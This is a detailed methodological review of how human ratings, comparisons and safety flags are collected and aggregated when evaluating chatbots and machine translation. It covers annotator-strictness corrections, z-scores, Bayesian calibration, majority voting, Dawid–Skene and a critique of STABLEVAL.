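On the Likert scale, agreement between raters on readability drops from 0.75 to 0.59 when differences in their strictness count as disagreement. Rankings can't show such a drop because a rater can't rank every response low. The open scale with a fixed reference did best, so Santhanam and Shaikh recommend continuous scales.

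One reason for doubt is that the highest value for readability, 0.95, is the only one in this comparison that the researchers did not mark as statistically significant. Annotators may also have agreed because they stayed close to the reference number instead of judging readability and coherence separately. With the human reply set at 100, ratings for the two qualities had a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.10 on the Likert scale. The study measured how consistently people rated responses, not whether the designs ranked the chatbots differently.

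Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) address the question of order more directly in *Peering Through Preferences*. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 for single responses, and choices between pairs of the same responses. When they converted the ratings into choices, the result differed from the direct choice in 58% of 500 human comparisons. This figure includes cases where one format gave a tie and the other a winner, so outright reversals were less common. People also disagreed with each other within a single format. In the direct choices, an annotator matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting a case as half a match when just one side declared a tie.

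The choice of format nevertheless changed which system looked better. The researchers built two systems from one small language model. Each generated several answers and kept the one its scoring program ranked highest. One scoring program was trained on ratings and the other on pairwise choices, all made by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Human judges then evaluated both systems' answers against those of a reference model. When the judges chose between answers, the choice-based system beat the original model's win rate by 11.2 points and the ratings-based system beat it by 5.3. When they rated the answers, the gains were 4 and 5 points. That one-point lead is too small to establish a winner, so it is safer to conclude that the choice-based system's substantial advantage in direct comparisons disappeared when people rated the answers.

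Ratings and comparisons may draw attention to different qualities. Bansal and colleagues noticed cases in which people gave the answer with more information a higher rating, but preferred the more accurate one when they saw both. If accuracy matters most to users, evaluators have reason to prefer comparisons in such cases, even though ratings give more detail.

### Comparisons with newer models

*Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?* (Popp, Keck and colleagues, 2025) compared four designs on more capable models. It used the versions of GPT-4, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Luminous Base available in early 2024, so even these models are several generations old. Annotators judged single answers to a question about a short workplace text and did not hold conversations with the models. Five people rated the answers on a five-point scale, five chose between two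 answers at a time, five picked the best and worst of four, and five marked whether each answer met a set of criteria.

GPT-4 ranked first overall and Mistral last in every design. Luminous Base was second when people chose between pairs, while Llama 2 was second in the other designs. Popp and colleagues acknowledge that they can't draw firm conclusions about the models because each design had five people. The correlations they report between designs are also lower than these overall rankings would produce, so the details may be unreliable.

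The researchers generated 20 answers with each model, kept one good and one bad answer, and averaged the marks for the two. GPT-4 won because its bad answer was still decent. On the good answers alone, Luminous Base would have come first in three of the designs and Llama 2 in the fourth. That ranking might reasonably suit someone who can generate several answers and keep the best, but anyone who needs every answer to be usable would prefer GPT-4.

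Rating all the answers also took less time than choosing between every pair, an average of 26 minutes compared with 61, because eight answers form 28 pairs. Popp and colleagues estimate that a full comparison of the four models would need 32 people and cost about €169 with ratings, or 299 people and about €3,673 with paired choices. These estimates are very rough because they are based on five people per design.

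More recent work uses language models as judges. In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), three AI judges each used five scoring formats. For every judge, the format determined how many ties the scores contained. A yes-or-no verdict leaves all the accepted answers tied, so a program that uses only some of them has to choose at random. Both formats that compared answers directly also favoured answers in particular positions, and the favoured position depended on the judge. The experiment doesn't show how people would judge the same answers, but it suggests that researchers who replace human annotators with AI will still need to choose a format carefully.

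## Experiments on correcting for strict and lenient annotators

Many studies assign models to annotators unevenly, so a model's score can rise or fall depending on how strict its annotators are. In the following invented example, two models are equally good. A lenient annotator always rates them 70 and a strict one always rates them 40.

| | Lenient annotator's ratings | Strict annotator's ratings | Mean |
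|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 40, 40, 40 | 47.5 |
| Model B | 70, 70, 70 | 40 | 62.5 |

Model B leads by 15 points only because the lenient annotator rated it more often. Subtracting each annotator's mean from their ratings makes all eight ratings zero and removes the gap.

### Where subtracting the mean goes wrong

The correction is less accurate when the models differ in quality. Suppose A is really 10 points better, so the lenient annotator gives it 80 and the strict one gives it 50. B still has the higher raw mean, 62.5 to 57.5. Subtracting each annotator's mean puts A ahead, but by 7.5 points instead of 10, because the strict annotator mostly rated the better model and so looks a little less strict than they are.

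Evaluators can avoid this error by estimating the models' scores and the annotators' strictness together. They assume that each rating is the sum of three parts,

$$x_{jm} = M_m + b_j + \text{error},$$

where $M_m$ is the model's score and $b_j$ is the annotator's bias, which is positive for a lenient annotator. They then choose the values that fit all the ratings best. Here both annotators put A 10 points above B, so the fit recovers the full 10 points.

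Subtracting each annotator's mean can also introduce errors when the raw ratings were right. Suppose two equally strict annotators rate different models. The first rates two good models 80 and 70, and the second rates two poor ones 50 and 40. After subtraction, each annotator's better model scores +5 and the other −5, so a model whose correct score is 50 ties with one whose correct score is 80. Estimating annotator strictness and model quality together doesn't help, because the ratings would be the same if the first annotator were 30 points more lenient, the two higher-rated models were equally good, and so were the two lower-rated ones.

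The joint fit needs the annotators to have some models in common. If the second annotator also rates the 70-point model and gives it 70, the joint fit shows that the two are equally strict and scores every model correctly. The same extra rating makes simple subtraction less accurate. The second annotator's mean is now 53.3, so the 70-point model gets +16.7 from them and −5 from the first annotator, an average of +5.8. The 80-point model still has +5, so it now ranks below the 70-point model, although the only annotator who rated both preferred it.

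### Bayesian calibration

In *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling*, Kulikov and Miller (2018) used a joint estimate of this kind to compare three chatbots. All three used the same trained language model and differed only in how they searched for a reply. Greedy search takes the most likely next word each time, while beam search tracks five partial replies at once. Iterative beam search repeats beam search 15 times, each time avoiding replies it has already explored. In a fourth condition, the workers talked to another person. Forty-one workers rated about 50 conversations per condition on a scale of 1 to 4, and also marked individual exchanges as good or bad.

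The method starts with assumptions about the quantities the researchers want to estimate. Chatbot $i$ has an unknown score $M_i$, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 around a centre that could be anywhere from 1 to 4. Annotator $j$ has an unknown bias $B_j$, which follows a bell curve around zero, also with a standard deviation of 1. The annotator's rating of the chatbot is then

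$$S_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(M_i + B_j,\; 1),$$

which means the sum of the two plus random noise. Bayes' rule combines these assumptions with the actual ratings to give a range of plausible values for each score. The researchers drew 150 values from this range and reported their average and spread.

The assumption that biases lie around zero makes the correction cautious. If the researchers knew the chatbots' true scores, and an annotator's $n$ ratings were on average $d$ points above them, the method would estimate that annotator's bias as

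$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,d.$$

The method would correct for half of an annotator's apparent leniency after one conversation and five sixths after five, which is about how many the average worker completed. It would also divide the excess between the chatbot and leniency when an annotator gives high ratings to the only chatbot they have rated and nobody else has rated it. Raw means would attribute the excess entirely to the chatbot, and subtracting the annotator's mean would attribute it entirely to leniency. With the variances Kulikov and Miller assumed, the method would attribute roughly two thirds to the chatbot. That share comes from the assumptions, since the ratings can't show how much of the excess is due to leniency.

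For exchanges marked good or bad, the researchers used a logistic version with a turn effect $T_k$, because chatbots may do worse later in a conversation. The probability of a mark is

$$\Pr(S_{ijk}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(M_i+B_j+T_k)}}.$$

The calibrated percentage is the share of marks expected from an annotator with no bias on a turn with no effect of its own.

| Condition | Rating, raw | Rating, calibrated | Good exchanges, raw | Good, calibrated | Bad exchanges, raw | Bad, calibrated |
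|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 2.56 | 2.30 | 45% | 28% | 38% | 54% |
| Beam search | 2.67 | 2.70 | 58% | 44% | 35% | 27% |
| Iterative beam search | 2.80 | 2.67 | 58% | 45% | 31% | 32% |
| Human | 3.62 | 3.37 | 76% | 76% | 7% | 4% |

Calibration swapped the ranks of the two kinds of beam search on both the overall rating and the share of bad exchanges. People stayed first and greedy search stayed last on every measure. The swap in the ratings means little, because the lead is only 0.03 and each score is uncertain by about 0.25. Drawing only 150 values adds a random error of about 0.02 to each average, so even rerunning the program on the same data could erase that lead.

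The change for greedy search matters more. In the raw ratings, greedy search scored 0.11 points below beam search, less than the standard error of that difference (0.18). After calibration, the gap was 0.40 points. Kulikov and Miller conclude that greedy search is significantly worse, but for the overall rating that conclusion depends heavily on the correction.

The calibrated scores are less precise than they first appear. The researchers report 2.56 ± 0.98 for greedy search before calibration and 2.30 ± 0.24 after it, but they warn that the ± figures aren't comparable, because the first is the spread of individual ratings and the second is the uncertainty of the score. The standard error of the raw mean is only about 0.14, although this ignores that several ratings came from the same person.

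The calibrated shares of bad exchanges look less trustworthy. The reported uncertainty for beam search is one percentage point, but with roughly 280 marked exchanges, chance alone would produce an error of almost three points, and uncertainty about annotators and turns should add to it. The program drew only 100 values after a warm-up of 30, so it may not have explored the full range of plausible answers.

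In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) applied the same method to a chatbot with and without a filter against self-contradiction. They collected 100 conversations for each version and used a scale from 1 to 5. Calibration narrowed the filtered version's lead from 0.23 (2.34 to 2.11) to 0.17 (2.38 to 2.21). It widened that version's lead in the share of replies consistent with its assigned character from 4 percentage points to 8. Calibration didn't change the order of the two versions on any measure.

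Both studies assume that an annotator's bias is the same for every chatbot. Statisticians have used similar methods to correct for strict examiners since the 1980s. The many-facet Rasch model, which *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies to ratings of hate speech, places each rater's severity on the same scale as the comments and the questions. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) objects that such methods usually treat severity as constant, although a rater may be harder on some subjects than on others or change over time. If an annotator dislikes only talkative chatbots, $B_j$ doesn't measure that dislike, and subtracting a constant won't correct for it.

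### Screening workers with a broken chatbot

Ji and colleagues dealt with carelessness and strictness separately in their study of ten chatbots. They removed careless workers first. Each worker also rated a broken chatbot, which gave random replies from other conversations with some of the words swapped for unrelated ones. The researchers discarded all of a worker's ratings unless those for the genuine chatbots were significantly higher than those for the broken one.

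A strict worker can pass this check as easily as a lenient one, because it doesn't require workers to agree or to give any particular score. The researchers preferred it to the usual method of including an excellent item that workers should rate highly, because anyone who gives everything a high score would pass that test. In the first run 173 of 249 workers passed, and in the second 139 of 248. The workers who failed had spent slightly longer on each conversation than those who passed (7.0 minutes against 6.5 in the first run), so haste alone doesn't explain their ratings. Ratings from pairs of workers who passed typically had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7, while the correlations for pairs who failed were spread roughly evenly across almost the whole range.

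One weakness is that the test is harder for some workers to pass than for others. In the first run, the five best chatbots averaged 47 out of 100 and the five worst averaged 32, so a worker who happened to get poor ones was less likely to show a clear difference. Sincere workers who found all the chatbots terrible would also have failed. The effect on the ranking was probably small, because the five worst chatbots still had 3,717 ratings after screening, almost as many as the 3,808 for the five best.

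### Raw and normalised orders

Ji and colleagues then converted the remaining workers' ratings to z-scores. The table compares the resulting ranks with those from the raw ratings. Some chatbots had a persona, a short list of facts about the character they were supposed to play.

| Chatbot | Run 1, raw | Run 1, z-scores | Run 2, raw | Run 2, z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
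| Poly-encoder | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Bi-encoder with persona | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Key-value memory network | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Key-value memory network with persona | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Poly-encoder with persona | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Sequence-to-sequence | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Sequence-to-sequence with persona | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| LSTM | 9 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| LSTM with persona | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

In the first run, normalising swapped the last two chatbots, which were 0.3 points apart on the raw scale. It did not change the ranking in the second run, or in a third run in which the researchers chose the topic of conversation. Recruiting new workers had a larger effect. Between the first two runs, 6 of the 45 pairs of chatbots changed order on z-scores.

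The correlation between the two runs was 0.969 with z-scores and 0.959 with raw ratings. For the question of whether the chatbot seemed robotic, raw ratings were more repeatable, with a correlation of 0.78 against 0.65 for z-scores. Normalising had little to correct because the study assigned chatbots at random and averaged more than 80 conversations per chatbot in each run, so each chatbot was rated by a similar mix of strict and lenient workers. The small gain from z-scores in this study is weak evidence about studies with five or ten annotators.

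### What the average over questions hides

The overall score is the plain average of the scores on seven questions, with "robotic" and "repetitive" reversed so that higher is always better. The table shows the z-scores of three chatbots in the first run.

| Question | Key-value memory network | Poly-encoder with persona | Sequence-to-sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 0.49 | 0.23 | −0.19 |
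| Fun | 0.38 | 0.20 | −0.21 |
| Consistent | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Fluent | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Stays on topic | −0.07 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Not robotic | −0.32 | −0.40 | −0.64 |
| Not repetitive | 0.68 | −0.19 | −0.45 |
| Average | 0.26 | 0.17 | −0.09 |

The key-value memory network, which picks its replies from a stock of existing ones, was the best of the ten chatbots at avoiding repetition but only eighth for consistency and seventh for staying on topic. Without the question about repetition, its average would fall to 0.19 and the poly-encoder with a persona would overtake it with 0.23. Someone who cared only about consistency and staying on topic would prefer the sequence-to-sequence chatbot, which came seventh overall.

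Equal weights also favour qualities that the questionnaire covers more than once. Across the ten chatbots, the scores for "interesting" and "fun" had a correlation of 0.99, so the average effectively counts one quality twice. Strictness corrections can't fix these problems, because the choice of questions and weights affects every annotator's ratings in the same way.

### Repeatable scores and valid scores

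The high correlation between the two runs shows that a similar group of workers, following the same instructions, will produce nearly the same scores. It doesn't show that the scores measure how good the chatbots are. If workers on Mechanical Turk tend to reward long replies, for example, they will do so equally in both runs. Both runs also give repetition a seventh of the total weight, so the correlation between them isn't evidence that this weight is right.

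Evaluators can test validity by including something whose quality they already know. Kulikov and Miller included human partners, who scored well above every chatbot. Ji and colleagues can't use their broken chatbot this way, because they had removed everyone who didn't rate it significantly lower. They do have some outside evidence on repetition. The workers' scores for it had a correlation of 0.84 with FED, an automatic measure that uses a language model to estimate how likely a complaint such as "Stop repeating yourself!" would be as the next message. FED's correlations with their scores for consistency, fluency and staying on topic were weak.

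In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), crowd workers rated translations either as text alone or as text with audio. A professional human translation, included as a reference, came last in both versions of the study, although it should have been among the best. The workers had passed quality checks, and their ratings went through the usual normalisation. The researchers concluded that the workers struggled to tell human translations from machine ones. Human translations can be poor too, but the agreement between the two versions doesn't show that this one was, because experiments that share a weakness tend to produce the same result.

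### Reliability with and without annotator effects

Estimates of reliability also depend on how researchers treat strictness. Müller and colleagues calculated two such estimates for their film conversations, and one of them, the one-way estimate, was zero for 17 of the 18 questions. It divides the variation in ratings into differences between conversations, $\sigma^2_c$, and everything else, $\sigma^2_e$. The crossed estimate separates everything else into differences in strictness between annotators, $\sigma^2_a$, and a remainder, $\sigma^2_r$:

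$$R_{\text{one-way}} = \frac{\sigma^2_c}{\sigma^2_c+\sigma^2_e}, \qquad R_{\text{crossed}} = \frac{\sigma^2_c}{\sigma^2_c+\sigma^2_a+\sigma^2_r}.$$

The researchers attribute the zeros to differences in strictness, but both formulas count those differences as noise, since the one-way version includes them in $\sigma^2_e$. If conversations account for 30% of the variation, strictness for 20% and the remainder for 50%, both formulas give 0.30. To remove the effect of strictness, the researchers would have to leave $\sigma^2_a$ out of the denominator, which would give 0.30/0.80, or about 0.38.

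Two other results also suggest that strictness doesn't explain the zeros. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that also falls when some annotators give higher ratings than others, was 0.28 for satisfaction, close to the crossed estimate of 0.30. For the question about transparency, both estimates were 0.22. Strictness would have to eliminate all the differences between conversations on 17 questions and have no effect on the eighteenth, although the same people answered all of them. A simpler explanation would be that the fitting program wrongly stopped at zero. If so, the crossed estimates are the ones to use, and the zeros are not evidence that annotators differ greatly in strictness.

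The crossed estimates can show how many annotators a study needs. If one annotator's reliability is $r$, the reliability of the average of $k$ annotators is

$$\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}.$$

Müller and colleagues treat 0.75 as the threshold for good reliability. To reach it, evaluators would need 7 annotators per conversation when rating satisfaction, but 22 when rating how human the recommender seemed. Adding questions helps less than adding annotators. Thirteen of the 18 questions fell into three groups with closely related answers, probably because annotators formed a general impression of each conversation that influenced most of their answers.

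### The dispute over z-scores in machine translation

Researchers have tested z-scores most thoroughly in machine translation. In 2017, WMT, an annual conference that ranks translation systems, adopted ratings from 0 to 100 as its main method and normalised each annotator's ratings. Originally, each annotator rated the same proportion of translations from every system. This changed in 2019, when WMT began showing whole documents so that annotators could judge sentences in context. Each annotator had time for only a few documents, and the systems that had translated them varied by chance.

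In *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, Knowles (2021) argues that z-scores can remove real differences in quality along with differences in strictness. In one of her examples, an annotator gives a translation 50 points. Its z-score is 0 if the other three translations in the task get 25, 50 and 75, but it rises to 0.39 if they get 0, 25 and 75, and falls to −0.39 if they get 25, 75 and 100. A system therefore gets a higher z-score when the translations beside it are worse. In simulations using real WMT data, Knowles found that the presence of very good or very bad systems could change the order of the others.

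In the 2020 data, the share of annotators who rated any human translations ranged from 8% for one language pair to 73% for another. For part of the data, WMT hadn't recorded who did which task, so it calculated the mean and standard deviation for each task's batch of translations instead of for each annotator. This made those z-scores even more dependent on which translations were in the batch.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence for z-scores. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, and three of them judged each translation. This let the researchers simulate many smaller studies by choosing different subsets of the ratings. They measured how often all the significant differences between systems in one simulated study had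 the same direction in another, a demanding form of ranking stability.

Z-scores made the rankings more stable in every design. The gain was large when some annotators rated more output from certain systems than from others, and when a few annotators did most of the rating. It was mostly modest when one annotator rated every system's version of a document and everyone did an equal share. For English–German, assigning all versions of a document to one person roughly doubled stability compared with assigning them freely. Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly, because z-scores help most in studies that don't follow their other recommendations. They also warn that a more stable ranking could be further from the true one. Knowles's objection could therefore still hold, since a bias that affects every simulated study in the same way wouldn't reduce stability.

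Annotators also differ in ways that z-scores can't correct. For several language pairs in 2022, WMT had each annotator rate the same set of about 100 translated segments, in addition to their other work. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) found that one annotator into Japanese never gave less than 52, while most of the others gave some scores below 25. These differences can't come from the translations, because everyone rated the same ones. Another annotator put almost all scores close to 33, 67 or 100, where the scale had marks. Normalising changes the average and spread of these scores but leaves them in three clumps.

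The most extreme annotator used only scores from 83 to 87. Those scores had a standard deviation of about 0.8, so normalising would turn a one-point difference into 1.3 standard deviations. One point can be as little as six pixels on the screen, according to earlier work on the method.

Researchers can base the correction on a shared set of items instead of the annotator's own mean. In *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022), annotators rated a set of translations for which the researchers already had agreed scores. If the agreed average was 3.0 and an annotator gave 3.2, the researchers subtracted 0.2 from all of that annotator's other ratings. This solves the problem of the annotator who saw only good models. Their ratings of the shared items would be close to the agreed scores, so the correction wouldn't lower their high ratings of the good models.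 However, rating the shared items is extra work. By Knowles and Lo's figures, 100 shared segments would add little for the median annotator into Chinese, who rated about 3,600 others, but proportionally more for the median annotator into Japanese, who rated only 800.

Recent translation studies still differ on whether to correct annotators' scores. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) follows Riley and colleagues in converting the translators' error scores to z-scores. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues rank systems by their plain averages and try to design the rating task so that no correction is needed. Their annotators rated every system's translation of a document, with up to four on the screen at once. Showing three instead of one cut the time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds and reduced the average difference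 between two annotators' scores from 20 points to 17. Ranking stability hardly changed, at 0.81 compared with 0.80. A translation scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger one appeared beside it, which matters little if the screens combine systems at random.

Evaluators of chatbots can copy this design when they compare single responses to the same message. The design is harder to use with live conversations, because each worker has time for only a few and no two are alike. A practical substitute would be to have every worker talk to the same one or two chatbots and estimate strictness from those ratings. The broken chatbot in the study by Ji and colleagues could partly serve this purpose, but almost everyone who passed the screening rated it near the bottom of their scale, so those ratings are of little use for estimating how generously each worker rates a good chatbot.

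## Flagged responses: any flag, majority vote or estimated probability

Annotator strictness affects flags as well as ratings. With flags, evaluators must also decide how many people have to flag a response before it counts as bad. In the following invented example, three annotators check 100 responses from each of two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with one flag | 12 | 0 |
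| Responses with three flags | 0 | 4 |
| Mean flag rate | 4% | 4% |
| Share with any flag | 12% | 4% |
| Share flagged by a majority | 0% | 4% |

Each model received 12 flags in 300 checks, so the mean flag rates tie. If one flag is enough to make a response bad, A is three times as bad as B. Under a majority vote, A is perfect. If $f_i$ of the $n$ annotators flag response $i$, and there are $N$ responses, the three rates are

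$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{f_i}{n}, \qquad \text{any} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f_i \ge 1], \qquad \text{majority} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f_i > n/2].$$

None of these three measures shows who flagged the responses. If all of A's flags came from one annotator, the annotators' flag rates for A are 12%, 0% and 0%. If each annotator flagged four responses, the rates are 4% each, the same as for B. Scattered flags look like occasional slips, while twelve from one annotator suggest that this person either misread the instructions or noticed something the others missed.

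The number of annotators also affects the any-flag and majority-vote results. Suppose each annotator wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, independently of the others. With three annotators, 6% of harmless responses get at least one flag, and with ten annotators, 18% do. Under majority vote, larger panels are less likely to flag a response that only a minority objects to. If a third of people object to a response, a panel of three has a 26% chance of voting against it, but a panel of 101 has almost none. The mean flag rate stays the same on average, so it is the only one of the three that evaluators can safely compare between studies with panels of different sizes.

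The gap between the rules can be large. In *ConvAbuse*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021) had at least three annotators label each of 6,837 messages that users sent to three chatbots. About 20% of all labels marked a message as abusive, but 27% of the messages had at least one such label.

### Whose flags a majority vote removes

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected enough labels to show what a majority vote leaves out. They asked 123 Americans to judge a chatbot's last reply in each of 350 conversations where people had tried to provoke an unsafe answer. They then removed 19 annotators for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 verdicts per conversation, whereas most studies have three to five.

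Each annotator answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A single "yes" made that person's overall verdict "unsafe", so the researchers had already applied an any-flag rule to the questions before combining verdicts from different annotators. An annotator who wrongly answered "yes" to 1% of the questions would call about 15% of harmless conversations unsafe. Of all the verdicts, 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

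Safety experts labelled the same conversations. In 30% of them, the experts said unsafe and the crowd's majority said safe, while the reverse happened in 4%. The chatbot's unsafe rate was therefore 26 percentage points lower by majority vote than by expert label. The experts also write the guidelines for such work and may have applied a stricter standard, so the crowd wasn't necessarily wrong. The study covered only one chatbot, so it's not possible to tell from the data whether the choice of label would change a ranking of chatbots.

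A majority of the 104 annotators is 53. Even if all 22 Latine annotators flagged a conversation, 31 others would still have to flag it to reach a majority. The 57 women could form a majority on their own, but no ethnic or age group was large enough to do so.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for flags that are lost in a majority vote. For each demographic group, they fitted a short list of rules to the group's majority label. A rule might classify a conversation as unsafe if it contains a false claim and the chatbot kindly changes the subject. They compared each list with one fitted to the overall majority label. Most groups had rules of their own that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe.

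Groups of annotators also disagreed. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot responded warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials considered this reply unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it.

The groups' own rules explained less of the disagreement for women, white people, Gen Z and people with degrees. Oesterling and colleagues note that these were the majority groups in their categories, so the overall label already reflected their views. That explanation is weak for ethnicity, because the original pool had 30 white annotators and 29 Black ones. Oesterling and colleagues also count 123 annotators, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed. Any random subset of annotators would sometimes disagree with the overall majority, so the disagreements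 alone don't prove that age or ethnicity caused them, and Oesterling and colleagues don't claim that they did.

*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) provides similar evidence from AI-generated images. It simulated the small panels that companies typically use. South Asian, Latinx and Black annotators flagged for bias 24 to 28 prompt-image pairs that other groups had marked as safe.

### Estimating which flags to believe

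The rules so far treat annotators as interchangeable. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each annotator is and weights their labels accordingly. It assumes that every response has a true class, here good or bad, which nobody observes directly.

Each annotator $r$ has a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities $\pi_r[c,o]$ that the annotator gives label $o$ to a response whose true class is $c$. For flags, two numbers determine the table, the share of bad responses the annotator flags and the share of good responses the annotator flags. The method also estimates $\mu_c$, the share of all responses in class $c$.

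Evaluators know neither the true classes nor the confusion matrices, but they can estimate each from the other using expectation–maximisation. They start with a guess at the classes, usually the majority vote, and calculate the confusion matrices by counting. They then use the matrices to calculate how likely each response is to be bad, and repeat both steps with the new estimates until the numbers stop changing.

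The E step calculates the probability that response $i$ belongs to class $c$, given its labels $y_{ir}$:

$$\gamma_{ic} = \frac{\mu_c \prod_r \pi_r[c, y_{ir}]}{\sum_{c'} \mu_{c'} \prod_r \pi_r[c', y_{ir}]}.$$

Suppose 5% of responses are bad, and each of three annotators flags 80% of bad responses and 5% of good ones. A response with one flag then has a 4% chance of being bad. With two flags the chance is 74%, and with three it is over 99%.

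The M step re-estimates the class shares and the confusion matrices, counting each response partly in each class according to those probabilities:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \gamma_{ic}, \qquad \pi_r[c,o] = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ir}=o}\gamma_{ic}}{\sum_i \gamma_{ic}}.$$

The sums for $\pi_r$ include only the responses that annotator $r$ labelled.

In the opening example, suppose annotator 1 is responsible for all 12 of A's flags. By majority vote, four of the 200 responses are bad. Annotator 1 flagged all four, plus 12 of the 196 supposedly good ones, so the M step gives this annotator a false-alarm rate of 6%. Annotators 2 and 3 flagged the same four and nothing else, so they appear perfect. The next E step therefore assigns zero probability of being bad to any response that both of them passed. The calculation stops there, with A at 0% and B at 4%, as under majority vote.

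The result can differ from a majority vote when annotators aren't equally reliable. Suppose again that 5% of responses are bad. Annotator 1 flags 90% of bad responses and 1% of good ones, while the other two are inattentive and each flag 30% of bad responses and 5% of good ones. If only annotator 1 flags a response, there is a 72% chance that it is bad, but a majority vote would pass it.

### STABLEVAL

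Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, use almost the same model. They compare it with a version of Dawid–Skene that assigns each response to its most likely class, so that a response with a 45% chance of being good counts as bad. STABLEVAL keeps the 45%. If a response in class $c$ is worth $v(c)$ points, the response's expected credit is

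$$\text{credit}(i) = \sum_c \gamma_{ic}\,v(c),$$

and a model's score is the average credit of its responses. With three classes, for example, $v$ might be 0 for incorrect, 0.5 for partly correct and 1 for correct. The researchers also add small artificial counts in the M step, which keep the estimates away from extremes when an annotator has labelled few responses.

They want rankings that don't depend on who happened to be in the panel, so they measure ranking stability by removing annotators at random:

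$$\text{Stability} = \mathbb{E}_{R'}\big[\tau_b(\text{ranking from } R,\ \text{ranking from } R')\big].$$

Here $R$ is the full set of annotators and $R'$ is a random subset of a fixed size. Without ties, Kendall's $\tau_b$ is the number of pairs of models in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1. If two rankings of six models differ only by a swap of two neighbours, $\tau_b$ is 13/15, or about 0.87.

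The researchers first tested the methods on synthetic labels for six imaginary models whose quality they had set. The error in the table is the root mean squared error, in points on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Synthetic test | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, 3 labels per response | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Error, 9 labels per response | 3.3 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Error, 40% adversarial annotators | 9.2 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
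| Stability, 3 labels per response | 0.985 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Stability, 9 labels per response | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.992 |

These results support modelling annotators, especially when many are adversarial, but they don't support choosing STABLEVAL over the older Dawid–Skene method, which had smaller errors in every test and the same stability to three decimal places. With three labels per response, STABLEVAL was less accurate than majority vote. All three methods were very stable. Even with 40% adversarial annotators, majority vote ordered 98.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 99.8% for STABLEVAL.

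One likely reason for the larger errors is that STABLEVAL uses the same class shares $\mu_c$ for every model, which pulls all the scores towards the overall average. Suppose half of all responses are good and three annotators are each right 80% of the time. A model with 90% good responses would score 76 with STABLEVAL and 82 with majority vote. With only one annotator, STABLEVAL would give it 64, however many responses that person judged. This contradicts the researchers' theoretical claim that, given enough responses, a subset of annotators will produce the same scores as the full set. With two classes, the pull would still leave the models in the right order.

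### MT-Bench and ConvAbuse

The strongest evidence for STABLEVAL comes from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions for chatbots, on which 65 annotators compared answers from six models. When the researchers removed annotators, the standard deviation of a model's rank averaged 0.26 places with majority vote, 0.22 with Dawid–Skene and 0.20 with STABLEVAL. The improvement is modest, and all three methods ranked the models in the same order when they used every annotator.

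The data also fit the method poorly. Annotators had compared pairs of answers, and Bonagiri and colleagues converted each win into "correct", each tie into "partly correct" and each loss into "incorrect". An answer that beats a weak model's answer and loses to a strong model's therefore gets contradictory labels, even if annotators agree on both comparisons. STABLEVAL then attributes some of that contradiction to unreliable annotators.

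How the researchers converted ties mattered more than how they combined labels. Under the standard conversion, GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 Turbo by 0.847 to 0.840. When they counted ties as wins, GPT-3.5 Turbo came first, by 0.939 to 0.930.

The labels in the ConvAbuse test describe abuse by users, so the scores don't measure the quality of the chatbots. Bonagiri and colleagues describe ELIZA and CarbonBot as "conversational safety agents" and give them scores of 0.193 and 0.043, but a higher score means that a chatbot's users were more abusive. ELIZA's higher score may also partly reflect how Cercas Curry and colleagues sampled the conversations. For ELIZA, they drew from groups of conversations with different shares of offensive keywords, while for CarbonBot, which had less data, they labelled everything.

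All the methods ranked these two chatbots in the same order, no matter how the researchers chose the annotators. This contradicts another of their theoretical claims, that majority vote can't be perfectly stable if a single vote decides the label of even one response. ConvAbuse must contain such responses, because annotators disagreed on more than a fifth of its messages and there were usually three annotators per message. A changed label can alter the ranking only if the models' scores are close.

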